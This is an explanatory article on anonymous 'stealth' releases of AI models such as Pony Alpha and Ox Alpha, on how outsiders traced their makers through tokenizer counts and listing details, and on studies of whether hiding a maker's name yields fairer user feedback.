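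|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a "hello world" function | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama, horse and unicorn emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Short Chinese phrase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A web address | 13 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| End-of-text marker known to GLM and Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen's turn-opening marker and "system" | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
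| Longer Chinese sentence | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| DeepSeek's start-of-text marker | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| GLM's two opening markers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The most telling strings are the special markers that each family of models uses to show, for example, where a text starts or where a user's turn begins. A tokenizer counts a marker as one token if it is in its vocabulary, and otherwise splits it into several. Pony Alpha used 11 tokens for DeepSeek's start-of-text marker and 7 for Qwen's turn marker followed by the word "system", so its vocabulary apparently contained neither marker. It used only two tokens for the pair of markers that GLM models use to open a text. This clue was available only because Z.ai had not set the service to split up markers typed by users like ordinary text.

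The 15-digit number was nearly as useful. Qwen2.5 used one token per digit, while the token counts for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 fit groups of three digits. Of the models compared, only Pony Alpha and GLM-4 used nine tokens.

GLM-4's token count differed from Pony Alpha's on only one string, the three emoji, which took nine tokens with GLM-4's tokenizer and seven with Pony Alpha's. davedean suggested that Z.ai had slightly updated the tokenizer, which would make Pony Alpha a new model rather than a further-trained GLM-4. This explanation conveniently turned the only mismatch into support for the theory, but it fits the figures in Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5*, published after the test. The report gives GLM-5 a vocabulary of 154,880 entries, compared with 151,552 for GLM-4.5. The extra 3,328 entries could easily account for the difference. If GLM-4 used three tokens for each emoji, for instance,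 a new entry for just one of them would reduce the total to seven. The report doesn't list the new entries, but GLM-5's tokenizer is public, so anyone can check by running the string through it.

The test covered only four tokenizers. It left out Moonshot's Kimi as well as Grok and Claude, two of the rival guesses. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer for its current models, so davedean could not have tested Claude this way. Still, an unrelated model would be very unlikely to have GLM's markers in its vocabulary and also split long numbers as GLM does. A more realistic possibility was that another company had retrained Z.ai's published weights. Such a model would normally keep Z.ai's tokenizer and match GLM-4 on nearly everything. The emoji result counts against this, since companies that retrain someone else's model seldom change its vocabulary.

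davedean was careful about how much the test had established. The post expresses "a high degree of confidence" only that Pony Alpha's tokenizer was very similar to GLM-4's. From that davedean concluded that the model was very likely a new one from Z.ai, and that it was likely GLM-5. A hypothetical GLM-4.8 would probably have had the same tokenizer, so the last step depended on weaker clues, namely the expected launch and the good reports of the model's output. The token test made those clues more useful. A February launch date fitted several labs, but once the tokenizer had narrowed the field to Z.ai, GLM-5 was the obvious candidate.

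### Xi's general rule

davedean's method needs a copy of each candidate's tokenizer. Xi, an independent researcher in Beijing, describes a version that needs only access to two running models. The tester sends both of them the same prompts and compares the counts they report.

Let *T*(*x*) be the number of tokens that a tokenizer makes out of a text *x*. A service places some hidden text *s* before the user's prompt *u*, so the count it reports is

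count(*u*) = *T*(*s*) + *T*(*u*).

If two services share a tokenizer but add different hidden texts, *s*₁ and *s*₂, then *T*(*u*) appears in both counts and cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other:

count₁(*u*) − count₂(*u*) = *T*(*s*₁) − *T*(*s*₂).

The right-hand side no longer includes the user's prompt, so the two counts must differ by the same amount for every prompt, whatever its length or language. That amount is the difference in length between the two hidden texts.

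The rule holds only if the hidden text stays the same from one prompt to the next, the services report their token counts honestly, and no token includes characters from both the hidden text and the prompt. If the difference in counts changes from prompt to prompt, either the tokenizers are different or one of these conditions has failed.

A constant difference is evidence of a shared tokenizer but not proof, because two different tokenizers can happen to produce one over a handful of prompts. Xi therefore requires more than three prompts, including at least one long Chinese text and one long English text, and accepts a match only if the difference is exactly the same every time.

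### The test on Ox Alpha

Xi tried the method on Ox Alpha on 23 August, three days before Z.ai revealed what it was. The token comparison was one of four stages. Xi first established the specifications listed at launch, using archived pages where necessary, because these can change. Ox Alpha was listed with a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the finished model had 1,310,720. Someone comparing the two figures later could have wrongly concluded that they belonged to different models.

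The next step was to search OpenRouter's catalogue, which then had 422 entries. Of these, 48 had the same context window as Ox Alpha, and 6 of those also had the same limit on the length of an answer. Three of the 6 had matching reasoning settings, and only one of those three accepted text, images and video.

The single entry left after the cut from 422 to 1 seems to have been Ox Alpha's own, so the cut was less decisive than it sounds. Xi names the three entries in the group before the last step as Ox Alpha, GLM-5.3 and "glm-latest", which appears to be another label for Z.ai's current model. GLM-5.3 handled only text, as 李 reported, and Xi says that no other entry in the catalogue had Ox Alpha's combination of inputs. The useful result came one step earlier, when the only other entries left were Z.ai's. Xi did not rely on the last step and took the group of six forward to the token test.

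In that test, Ox Alpha's count was always 75 tokens higher than GLM-5.3's, on short questions and on long texts in both languages, and always 75 higher than GLM-5.2's. The operator was evidently adding 75 more tokens of hidden text to Ox Alpha's prompts, and some of that may have been an instruction not to name its maker.

The long texts were essential for ruling out false matches. On three short prompts, Step-3.7-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, also differed from Ox Alpha by always 75 tokens. Tencent's Hy3 differed by 72, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 2 or 4, which Xi counted as nearly constant. A tester who used only those prompts would have found three false matches along with the two true ones. Over a set of 20 prompts that included longer texts, the difference ranged from 69 to 77 for Step-3.7-Flash, from 68 to 77 for Hy3 and from −1 to 5 for Kimi K3. For the GLM models it stayed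 at 75. Short questions consist mostly of common words, which many tokenizers treat alike, so different tokenizers can easily give the same total. Their totals are more likely to differ on long texts.

davedean's strings were all short, but this doesn't undermine the result for Pony Alpha. Most of them were not ordinary questions. davedean had chosen markers, digits and several scripts because tokenizers tend to treat them differently, and each of the three rivals failed on at least six strings.

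In a separate run of 16 prompts, Xi got two different counts from Ox Alpha for the same English prompt, 105 tokens and then 20, while the other models' counts stayed at 30. The first count gives the usual difference of 75 and the second gives −10. Xi left the prompt out under a rule that excludes any prompt for which the anonymous model gives inconsistent counts. The rule is reasonable, since a tokenizer cannot split the same text in two ways, but it means the perfect record excludes one prompt.

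After the reveal, Xi compared the saved token counts with those of the public GLM-5.3-Flash. A short Chinese question had taken 102 tokens with Ox Alpha and took 27 with the public model. A long Chinese text went from 198 to 123, and a long English one from 197 to 122. The difference was 75 each time. Z.ai's own service gave the same counts as OpenRouter.

According to 李, Davis had independently found the same 75-token difference from GLM-5.3 over 25 prompts. Davis thought video token counts were even stronger evidence. On four test videos, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as GLM-5V-Turbo, a Z.ai model that can process video, while models from Xiaomi and Alibaba used different numbers. This test would not have worked on Pony Alpha, because GLM-5 handles only text.

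### Families, versions and forged counts

A shared tokenizer identifies a model's family, but not which member of the family it is. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both differed from Ox Alpha by exactly 75 tokens, so the counts could not distinguish between them. Xi chose the GLM-5.3 line because of the catalogue settings, but did not predict that Ox Alpha was the Flash variant. The Flash variant had a new design, with 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active at once, but it still used the family's tokenizer. Davis also tried to estimate the model's size from its speed. Ox Alpha generated text at about the same rate as GLM-5V-Turbo, so Davis guessed that it was about as large, with 744 billion parameters and 40 billion active. Davis identified the right company, but the size estimate was more than double the actual figure.

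Token counts can't show whether Pony Alpha was the same checkpoint as the launched GLM-5. Even if Z.ai had trained the model further between the test and the launch, the counts would have stayed the same as long as it didn't change the vocabulary.

Ox Alpha is also the only model on which Xi has tested the full method before a reveal. Z.ai had not yet confirmed that the model was its own, but Davis had publicly declared "99%" certainty that it was on 21 August, two days before Xi's measurements. Xi kept dated files but did not publish a sealed prediction, and now recommends that testers publish one. Xi also checked the listings of ten earlier stealth models whose makers were already known. Pony Alpha's listing, for example, gave a 200,000-token context window, which matched GLM-5's exactly. The check shows that launch listings are usually accurate, but not that anyone could have identified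 the models from them. Xi declined to name a maker for a model called Aurora because its 128,000-token window was too common to be strong evidence.

A determined operator could also falsify the token counts. Xi built a service advertised as GLM-5.3 that sent every prompt to a Kimi model and replaced the real counts with those GLM-5.3 would have produced. The fake passed the token test, but when asked what it was, the model identified itself as Kimi, from Moonshot. Self-identification is weak evidence on its own, but here it contradicted the falsified counts and exposed the forgery. Pony Alpha showed no such contradiction. Its token counts matched GLM's, and when it named itself at all, it reportedly identified itself as GLM.

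## What counts as a stealth release: Pony Alpha beside other cases

Pony Alpha was a stealth release because anyone with an OpenRouter account could use it, Z.ai chose to withhold its name, and the company had not yet launched the model. A release must meet all three conditions to count. A leak happens without the maker's consent, and some users mistook Pony Alpha for one. In a closed beta, the maker picks the testers, who usually know whose product they have. In a named preview, such as OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, the public gets an unfinished model with the company's name on it. Closed betas and named previews can also give a lab bug reports and usage data, so only a stealth release raises the question of what the lab gains by hiding its name.

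A lab can withhold its name without expecting to keep it secret. Roo Code, which makes a coding agent, offered two of the early anonymous models, Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, and described the work in *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider*. The team wanted to prevent accidental leaks and discourage casual identification. It accepted that determined reverse engineers would identify the maker, and thought "good enough" secrecy suited a two-week trial.

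### Two hard cases: Pony Alpha and Big Pickle

Kilo's hint to its users doesn't disqualify Pony Alpha as a stealth release by Roo Code's standard. Kilo still withheld the lab's name and called the model "definitely still an alpha release". If Kilo had named Z.ai, Pony Alpha would have been a named preview for Kilo's users and a stealth release for everyone else.

Xi classifies Pony Alpha as "semi-disclosed", meaning its OpenRouter page named the true model. That label apparently describes the page after the reveal, when OpenRouter added its note about GLM-5. The copy davedean made on 8 February, during the test, does not name the model's maker.

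Big Pickle is harder to classify. OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, offers it through a model service called Zen. According to Xi, Zen began offering an anonymous model called Code Supernova on 2 October 2025 and replaced it with Big Pickle on 18 November. When Xi checked on 28 August 2026, more than nine months later, nobody had revealed Big Pickle's maker.

The public can use Big Pickle and its maker is anonymous, but the model may already have been launched. Xi compared its 200,000-token context window with the published figures for several candidates and found that GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 fitted best. Xi had only low to medium confidence in this result, partly because Zen did not provide the token counts needed for a tokenizer test. If the guess is right, Big Pickle was by August a nickname for a model that Z.ai had already launched.

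The dates also cast doubt on Xi's guess. Big Pickle appeared almost three months before GLM-5 launched, so if Xi is right, either OpenCode was serving a very early version or someone later changed the model behind the name. GLM-4.6, an older model that Xi's comparison did not include, could also fit. It too has a 200,000-token window, according to the list of Z.ai's models in OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026). Big Pickle may have begun as a stealth release, but a codename with no end date is more like a supermarket's own brand, where the shop never plans to name the manufacturer.

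### The main cases since 2025

Xi counted 20 stealth releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026, using a looser definition that includes Big Pickle. Xi had both the model's real identity and a record of its listing at launch for ten of them, which came from OpenAI, xAI, Xiaomi, Z.ai, the chip company NVIDIA and the French lab Mistral. NVIDIA tested Nemotron Nano 2 VL as Andromeda Alpha, and Mistral tested Mistral Large 3 as Bert-Nebulon Alpha. The table gives the best-known cases, along with Ox Alpha.

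| Codename | Maker | Test began | Time to reveal | Launched as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | OpenAI | April 2025 | Under two weeks | GPT-4.1 |
| Optimus Alpha | OpenAI | April 2025 | Under a week | GPT-4.1 |
| Sonoma Dusk Alpha and Sonoma Sky Alpha | xAI | September 2025 | About two weeks | Grok 4 Fast |
| Polaris Alpha | OpenAI | November 2025 | About a week | GPT-5.1 |
| Sherlock Think Alpha | xAI | November 2025 | Under a week | Grok 4.1 Fast |
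| Pony Alpha | Z.ai | 6 February 2026 | 5 days | GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | Xiaomi | 11 March 2026 | At least 7 days | MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Healer Alpha | Xiaomi | 11 March 2026 | At least 7 days | MiMo-V2-Omni |
| Ox Alpha | Z.ai | 20 August 2026 | 6 days | GLM-5.3-Flash |

Pony Alpha's five days were fairly typical. These tests usually lasted a week or two and ended when the company launched the model. The pattern partly reflects how the cases were chosen, though, because the time to reveal can be measured only for models that have been revealed. Including Big Pickle would stretch the range from days to months.

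The list includes well-known companies as well as little-known ones. OpenAI, which had the most famous name in the industry, hid it at least three times. It used two codenames for GPT-4.1, and xAI used two for Grok 4 Fast, so a count of codenames overstates the number of models.

A test version can differ from the product that follows it. Polaris Alpha's listing gave a context window of 262,144 tokens, while OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a 400,000-token window. Xi found no such difference between Pony Alpha and GLM-5.

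### Hunter Alpha, which many took for DeepSeek's

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, a month after Z.ai claimed Pony Alpha as its own. It was free, and its profile listed one trillion parameters and a context window of up to one million tokens. Healer Alpha appeared the same day with a smaller context window, but it accepted images, audio and video as well as text.

Many developers thought Hunter Alpha was V4, DeepSeek's next model. Chinese media had reported that V4 could launch as early as April, and the size and context window they expected were close to those on Hunter Alpha's profile. When Reuters questioned the model for *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, it answered that it was Chinese and had learned mostly from Chinese text. It put the end of its training data at May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. It would not name its developer. Daniel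 Dewhurst, an AI engineer, told Reuters that the strongest clue was the model's reasoning style, which is hard to disguise and tends to reflect a model's training.

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, thought the model was probably not DeepSeek V4, because its token handling and signs of its architecture differed from DeepSeek's existing models. Others suspected Z.ai. According to Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026), both models were still anonymous a week after the listing, and developers were split between DeepSeek V4 and a supposed GLM-6.

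Xiaomi, better known for its phones, had made both models, so both camps were wrong. It launched them as MiMo-V2-Pro and MiMo-V2-Omni. Xi quotes Xiaomi's release material, which calls Hunter Alpha "an early anonymous version of mimo-v2-pro". Like OpenRouter's description of Pony Alpha as an early testing version, that wording leaves unclear how much the model changed before launch.

Almost all the evidence for DeepSeek could also have fit another Chinese lab. Several were building very large models with long context windows, and two labs can easily stop collecting training data in the same month. The expected launch of V4 made these coincidences look like confirmation. GLM-5's expected launch had the same effect in February, but davedean had also compared Pony Alpha's token counts with those of an earlier GLM model. Ozkul's objection was closer to that kind of evidence, and it could count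 against DeepSeek without showing that the maker was Xiaomi, a company few people seem to have considered.

By Sunday 15 March, Hunter Alpha had processed more than 160 billion tokens, according to OpenRouter statistics cited by Reuters. That is about 32 billion a day over five calendar days, not far from the 40 billion reported for Pony Alpha's first day. (Intelligibberish gives the same total for Hunter and Healer together, so Hunter's share may have been smaller.) Much of the traffic came from coding tools and from OpenClaw, a framework for agents that plan tasks and operate other software. Many users presumably believed they were trying DeepSeek's next model, when it was in fact Xiaomi's, released without the company's name.

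### Ox Alpha

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 under its own name on 14 August 2026. Six days later it put a smaller, faster related model online as Ox Alpha, without a maker's name. By then OpenRouter had a regular procedure for such tests. Pony Alpha's identifier had begun with "openrouter", as if the platform had made the model, but Ox Alpha's was "stealth/ox-alpha". In *Ox Alpha*, OpenRouter explains that the developer was a third party that had chosen to remain anonymous, and that OpenRouter only passed requests along. OpenRouter also had separate terms for stealth models.

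OpenCode offered the model from the same day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026), OpenCode advertised a capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day, around a hundred times what all the models on OpenRouter together had processed daily in late 2025. Actual use could be lower than the advertised capacity, but the figure suggests a much larger operation than the one behind Pony Alpha. OpenCode promised a week of free access, and OpenRouter told its users that free access there would end on 24 August.

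Early praise for Ox Alpha went beyond the evidence, as it had with Pony Alpha. Ben Davis, whose token measurements helped identify the model, ran it on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Ox Alpha scored above 80 percent, compared with 65 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 52 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Davis warned that ten tasks were too few to be reliable. On the full set, the large lead disappeared, and Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6-sol at a medium setting.

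Ox Alpha's traffic grew quickly. An early snapshot of its page shows three coding or general-purpose agents sending it more than 1.5 billion tokens each. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Code, which people can connect to other companies' models. BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026) reports over 340 million requests through OpenRouter in a week, or about 560 a second, more than for any other model. This figure can't be compared with Pony Alpha's 40 billion tokens because requests vary too much in length.

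Ox Alpha's maker was much easier to identify than Hunter Alpha's. Davis and Xi both found a close match with Z.ai's tokenizer, and a fingerprinting tool by the developer unclecode also ranked GLM-5.3 first. Z.ai had earlier tested GLM-5 anonymously, which made the match easier to believe. Some testers instead suggested Xiaomi, which also had a record of anonymous tests, and one reading of the token counts pointed to an OpenAI encoding.

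On 26 August, Z.ai revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Many people had expected this, according to OODA Loop's *Surprise*. As with GLM-5, Z.ai launched the model and published its weights at the same time as it revealed the name. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) describes the model as the first in the GLM-5 series that Z.ai had built from the start to handle images and video as well as text. Z.ai also said that Chinese-made chips had served every request during the test, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*.

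During the test, one unnamed provider served all of Ox Alpha's traffic on OpenRouter. Once the weights were public, any company with suitable hardware could run the model, and OpenRouter later listed 36 providers for GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai was one of them, charging $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, while several others charged less. The anonymous test was therefore the only time Z.ai, or whoever ran the servers for it, could see all of the model's traffic on the platform.

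### Z.ai's unconfirmed codenames

Z.ai has two confirmed stealth releases, Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha. It may also have released at least two other codenamed models, Pony Alpha 2 and Omen Alpha.

*Pony Alpha 2*, a short online write-up, describes a model tuned for OpenClaw. The model was faster than GLM-5 and better at calling tools (running outside programs such as a web search), but weaker at pure coding. In one test, it built a film-tracking app in three minutes.

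That description closely resembles GLM-5-Turbo, which Z.ai launched in March 2026 as a faster variant of GLM-5 for the same kind of work. In VentureBeat's comparison, based on OpenRouter's measurements, GLM-5-Turbo took 8.16 seconds on average to complete a request, while GLM-5 took 9.34 to 11.23 seconds depending on the provider. GLM-5-Turbo failed on 0.67 percent of tool calls, against at least 2.33 percent for GLM-5. The response time fits less well, because Pony Alpha 2 responded to tool calls almost instantly, according to the write-up, while GLM-5-Turbo took nearly three seconds to begin an answer, longer than GLM-5 took on several other companies' servers. The test service could have been faster because few people were using it.

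Pony Alpha 2 was probably an early GLM-5-Turbo, but this is an inference from what the two models were good at. VentureBeat's long article on the launch doesn't mention the codename, and Z.ai is not known to have connected them. Either way, Pony Alpha 2 is a doubtful example of a stealth release and was closer to a named preview. Z.ai had publicly claimed the name Pony Alpha in February, so the name Pony Alpha 2 strongly suggested who had made the model.

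Omen Alpha appeared on 4 September, nine days after the Ox Alpha reveal. It was available on OpenCode's $10-a-month Go plan, according to 凤凰网's *匿名AI模型再现* (2026). Anyone could subscribe, so the model was public, though not free. It was still heavily subsidised, as the subscription included Omen Alpha use worth $100 at OpenCode's reference prices, enough for about 57,900 typical requests a month. Xi's tests of anonymous models had covered only free ones.

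The main evidence that Omen Alpha came from Z.ai was a file path on OpenCode's data page that placed the model under "zhipu". Users concluded that it was a new GLM. The path is better evidence than a codename because OpenCode presumably knew its supplier, but it could also have been a mistake or a leftover. The reference prices for input, output and stored input were each about a third higher than Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.3-Flash, which is consistent with Omen Alpha being a somewhat larger model from the same family.

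But Omen Alpha had a 500,000-token context window, and none of the Z.ai models that OpenRouter lists alongside GLM-5.3-Flash has a window that size. This doesn't rule Z.ai out, since Polaris Alpha's window also changed before launch. Z.ai is not known to have confirmed that it made Omen Alpha, and nobody has tied the codename to a launched model.

### New cases since September 2026

Other companies have kept using the method. Union Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 16 September, free and with a context window of 262,144 tokens. 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* reports traffic of about 2 billion tokens on the first day and a total of more than 100 billion soon afterwards. The first-day figure probably covers only a few hours, since the model went online in the evening, Chinese time. One tester thought it wrote like GPT, while others compared it with GLM-5.3-Flash and suspected Z.ai again.

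According to OpenRouter's *Stealth*, Union Alpha was Pareto, a model from a company called Unbiased, not from OpenAI or Z.ai. Outsiders usually identify an anonymous model by comparing it with the same lab's earlier ones, which works poorly when the lab has few or no well-known models. Z.ai could expect people to recognise a new GLM within days, while a newcomer can stay hidden for longer, although it has less of a reputation to hide.

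Space Bunny Alpha appeared a week after Union Alpha, with fast answers and a one-million-token context window. MiniMax later revealed that it was MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each of the two old listings now ends with the launched model's name and a link to it.

The most recent case is Crouton Alpha, which OpenRouter added on 3 November. It is a lightweight model for the small, repetitive steps of a larger job, and OpenRouter suggests pairing it with a stronger model for planning. It was free and had a context window of about 1.05 million tokens. Its maker was still anonymous on 8 November.

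## Whether hiding the maker's name gives fairer feedback

Z.ai says it tested GLM-5 anonymously to get fair feedback. The paper *GLM-5* says that removing the brand ensured the feedback was "pure and unbiased". It also says that anonymity let the company "transcend geopolitical biases", and that the reveal silenced doubts about whether Chinese models could compete with the best.

This argument works only if four things are true. A maker's name must affect how people judge a model, or Z.ai gained nothing by hiding it. Users must not have known who made the model. Nothing else about the test, such as the price or the excitement, can have raised or lowered their opinions. And the people who tried Pony Alpha must resemble GLM-5's later users, since fair opinions from the wrong group would still mislead the company.

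Experiments show that labels sway people, though the evidence is weaker for nationality than Z.ai implies. The rest of Z.ai's argument has less support, and the team's own figures count against part of it.

### How labels affect judgement

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each participant first saw a page introducing a model from the same family, with its name, release year and capability scores. A third saw the page for the model they were about to use, a third saw one for a better model (so someone using GPT-3.5 might have expected GPT-5), and a third saw one for a worse model.

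Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. After both groups had spent three tasks writing and making images with the model, their opinions were closer, but a gap remained. The label did not affect the quality of the finished work, which depended only on the model.

The study also found that whether people's opinions rose or fell depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, and hardly at all on how well their work had turned out. This supports Z.ai's decision to hide its name, but it also suggests that users' impressions reflect more than quality even when the name is hidden.

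*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) found a similar effect with invented models. British participants chose between two models with the same made-up name, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. In the group that also saw energy ratings, 68 of 173 people chose the three-star model, which had the better energy rating. They were less satisfied with their model than the people who chose the five-star one, and thought its quality was lower. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because participants picked their own model and those who picked three stars may have differed in other ways from those who picked five.

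Both experiments varied a model's supposed rank, but Z.ai was worried about the effect of its nationality. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested nationality directly. They told 403 American adults that they would debate a new chatbot, either an American one named DiscoveryAI or a Chinese one named ZhengheAI. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their view of government surveillance or social media.

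Before the debate, participants had slightly less "human-like trust" (trust in good intentions and integrity) in the Chinese chatbot than in the American one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they trusted its competence just as much. Afterwards, they rated the two as about equally objective and had changed their minds by about the same amount with either one.

That fits poorly with Z.ai's account, since feedback on a coding model is mostly about competence. But it doesn't refute the account, because the participants were ordinary adults rather than programmers, they were debating rather than coding, and the description they read called both chatbots state-of-the-art. Z.ai's main disadvantage may have been a belief that Chinese models are a step behind American ones. That is an expectation about rank, and rank did affect people's opinions in the other two experiments.

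A more specific accusation can also do more damage than a nationality. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive after a short message warned people that it was biased against their political party. Chinese models often face accusations of this kind. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared the mood of 668,063 Reddit posts about AI models before and after each major release. The mood worsened most after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, when the share of positive posts fell by 8.1 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 16. People praised the engineering but worried about censorship, access and reliability.

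Some of those worries are reasonable. A model that avoids certain political subjects has a real limitation, and a developer may have good reasons not to send a client's code to a company in another country. An anonymous test sets such objections aside, which helps Z.ai judge how well the model codes but is less useful for predicting how many people will adopt GLM-5 once they know where it comes from.

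Makers' names strongly affect how AI models grade other models' work. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) put false makers' names on texts. The "Claude" label raised scores and the "Gemini" label lowered them, whichever model had written the text, and preferences shifted by as much as 50 percentage points. The graders may have picked up human prejudices from their training data, but that is a guess. None of the experiments with people put rival makers' names on the same piece of code, which would directly test Z.ai's claim.

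### What users thought they were testing

Z.ai's paper *GLM-5* gives a "preliminary statistic" on which model users thought Pony Alpha was. It reports that 25 percent guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20 percent DeepSeek and 10 percent Grok. The rest, about 45 percent, correctly guessed GLM-5, which was the most common answer.

The team doesn't give a sample size or explain how it collected the guesses. The shares add up to 100 percent without Qwen, Kimi or people who had no idea, so the team presumably counted only users who named one of the four. People who post guesses about a model's maker probably follow AI more closely than those who just use the model, so the share of all users who suspected Z.ai could have been much lower than 45 percent. That share probably also rose during the five days, as Kilo's hint and davedean's token counts reached more people.

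Even if the figures are only roughly right, they weaken the claim about geopolitics. DeepSeek is Chinese too, so about 65 percent of the guesses named a Chinese lab. Anyone who guessed a Chinese lab and was prejudiced against Chinese AI had the same reason to mark the model down as if it had carried Z.ai's name. Anonymity could have prevented this bias only among the 35 percent who suspected an American company and among people who didn't guess.

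Wrong guesses can also distort feedback. A user who thought Pony Alpha was an unreleased Claude was in much the same position as Morabito's participants who expected a better model. An example with invented numbers shows how the effects might combine. Suppose that believing a model is GLM or DeepSeek lowers its rating by 0.4 points out of 10, believing it is Claude raises the rating by 0.4, and Grok makes no difference. Under its own name, the model would lose 0.4 points. With Z.ai's shares of guesses, the average effect in the anonymous test would be

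0.45 × (−0.4) + 0.20 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0 = −0.16.

Hiding the name would have removed more than half, but not all, of the bias in this case. If Claude's name raised scores by more than about one point, the test would have overstated the model's quality instead.

The calculation treats a guess about the maker as equal to a label, which probably overstates the guess's effect. Someone who thinks a model might be GLM-5 is less sure than someone who reads the name on the page. Also, a user who was impressed on Friday and guessed Claude on Saturday formed an opinion before having a name in mind, and may have guessed Claude because the model was good.

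Hiding a model's name also leaves its style visible. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions and tended to favour answers from their own model, even when the names were hidden. Showing them the names reduced this favouritism by only about 8 percent. The judges were probably responding to familiar features such as style and formatting. People may not react in the same way, but regular GLM users had similar clues, and some noticed Pony Alpha's resemblance to GLM.

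Z.ai could have better measured the effect of its name by comparing users' ratings before and after the reveal. Kilo kept the model free for a while after the reveal but called it GLM-5, so a change in ratings would have come largely from the name, apart from the launch publicity and any difference between the two versions. The team's account of the test includes neither this comparison nor any ratings.

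### The price, the mystery and the volunteers

Pony Alpha was free, which probably helped its reputation, because developers may be less demanding when they don't have to decide whether a model is worth the money. When users called it nearly as good as Opus 4.5, some of them may have meant that it was remarkably good for a free model. Z.ai charged for GLM-5 after the launch, so the praise may not fully apply to the paid product.

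How the mystery affects feedback is harder to judge. In Morabito's experiment, people who expected a weak model raised their opinion of it with use, but still ended up with a lower opinion than people who had expected a strong one. The surprise of a good answer might therefore not make up for low expectations. Expectations of Pony Alpha weren't low anyway, even without Z.ai's name. OpenRouter's listing called it "cutting-edge", Kilo advertised it enthusiastically, and there were rumours of a leak from a leading lab.

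High expectations can also change how people use a model. One task in the same experiment was to invent funny phrases from sets of letters. Morabito and colleagues found that people who expected a better model sent more and shorter messages and stuck more closely to the model's wording, while those who expected a worse one contributed more themselves. A lab that studied only the conversations could mistake this difference in behaviour for a difference in the model.

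The feedback also came from a self-selected group. To try Pony Alpha in its first days, people needed an account on a service for programmers, an interest in new models, and some free time. They had to accept that an unidentified company would keep every prompt, which would have put off many people with confidential code, including most employees of large companies. Those companies are among the customers a lab most wants. The volunteers may have been very good judges of a web page or a small game, but their approval is weaker evidence of how well the model would handle a year of maintenance on a bank's software.

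One reasonable defence of Z.ai is that enthusiasts' opinions matter commercially even if they aren't representative, because enthusiasts are usually the first to adopt a new model and others copy them. Enthusiasts also find faults quickly, but Z.ai could learn about faults without hiding its name. Its team built a test of 450 cases from instructions that earlier models had failed to follow, and another of 200 cases from failed attempts to use tools. Users of Z.ai's products had reported those failures.

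The company also ran a more controlled test that kept brand out of the results. *GLM-5* describes a test of conversation in several languages, in which annotators scored unnamed models' answers from 1 to 10 against fixed criteria. The test has only 141 items, far fewer than the requests Pony Alpha received, but the annotators all judged the same tasks, and none chose a model because it was free or mysterious.

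### Blind comparisons on Arena

Arena, which many people still call LMArena or Chatbot Arena, combines some of this control with a large number of voters. In its blind votes, both answers to a prompt are free and come from unnamed models, so neither has an advantage in price or anonymity. Voters can also compare the two answers, while a developer trying only Pony Alpha had no second answer to compare.

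The site turns the votes into scores with a method named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, which takes account of the strength of each model's opponents. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the probability that the first one wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison, and a model with a 17-point lead has about a 52 percent chance. A small difference in quality can therefore move a model several places up or down a crowded ranking.

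Arena's voters are also volunteers, and they may recognise a model's style or prefer a certain kind of answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a lab can train for the voters' taste. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test that closely tracks Arena's rankings. The gains on other tasks were limited.

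Their main criticism is of private testing, in which Arena let some companies enter unreleased models under aliases, collect votes and then decide which score to publish. In battles they recorded between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image ranking. They found none from universities.

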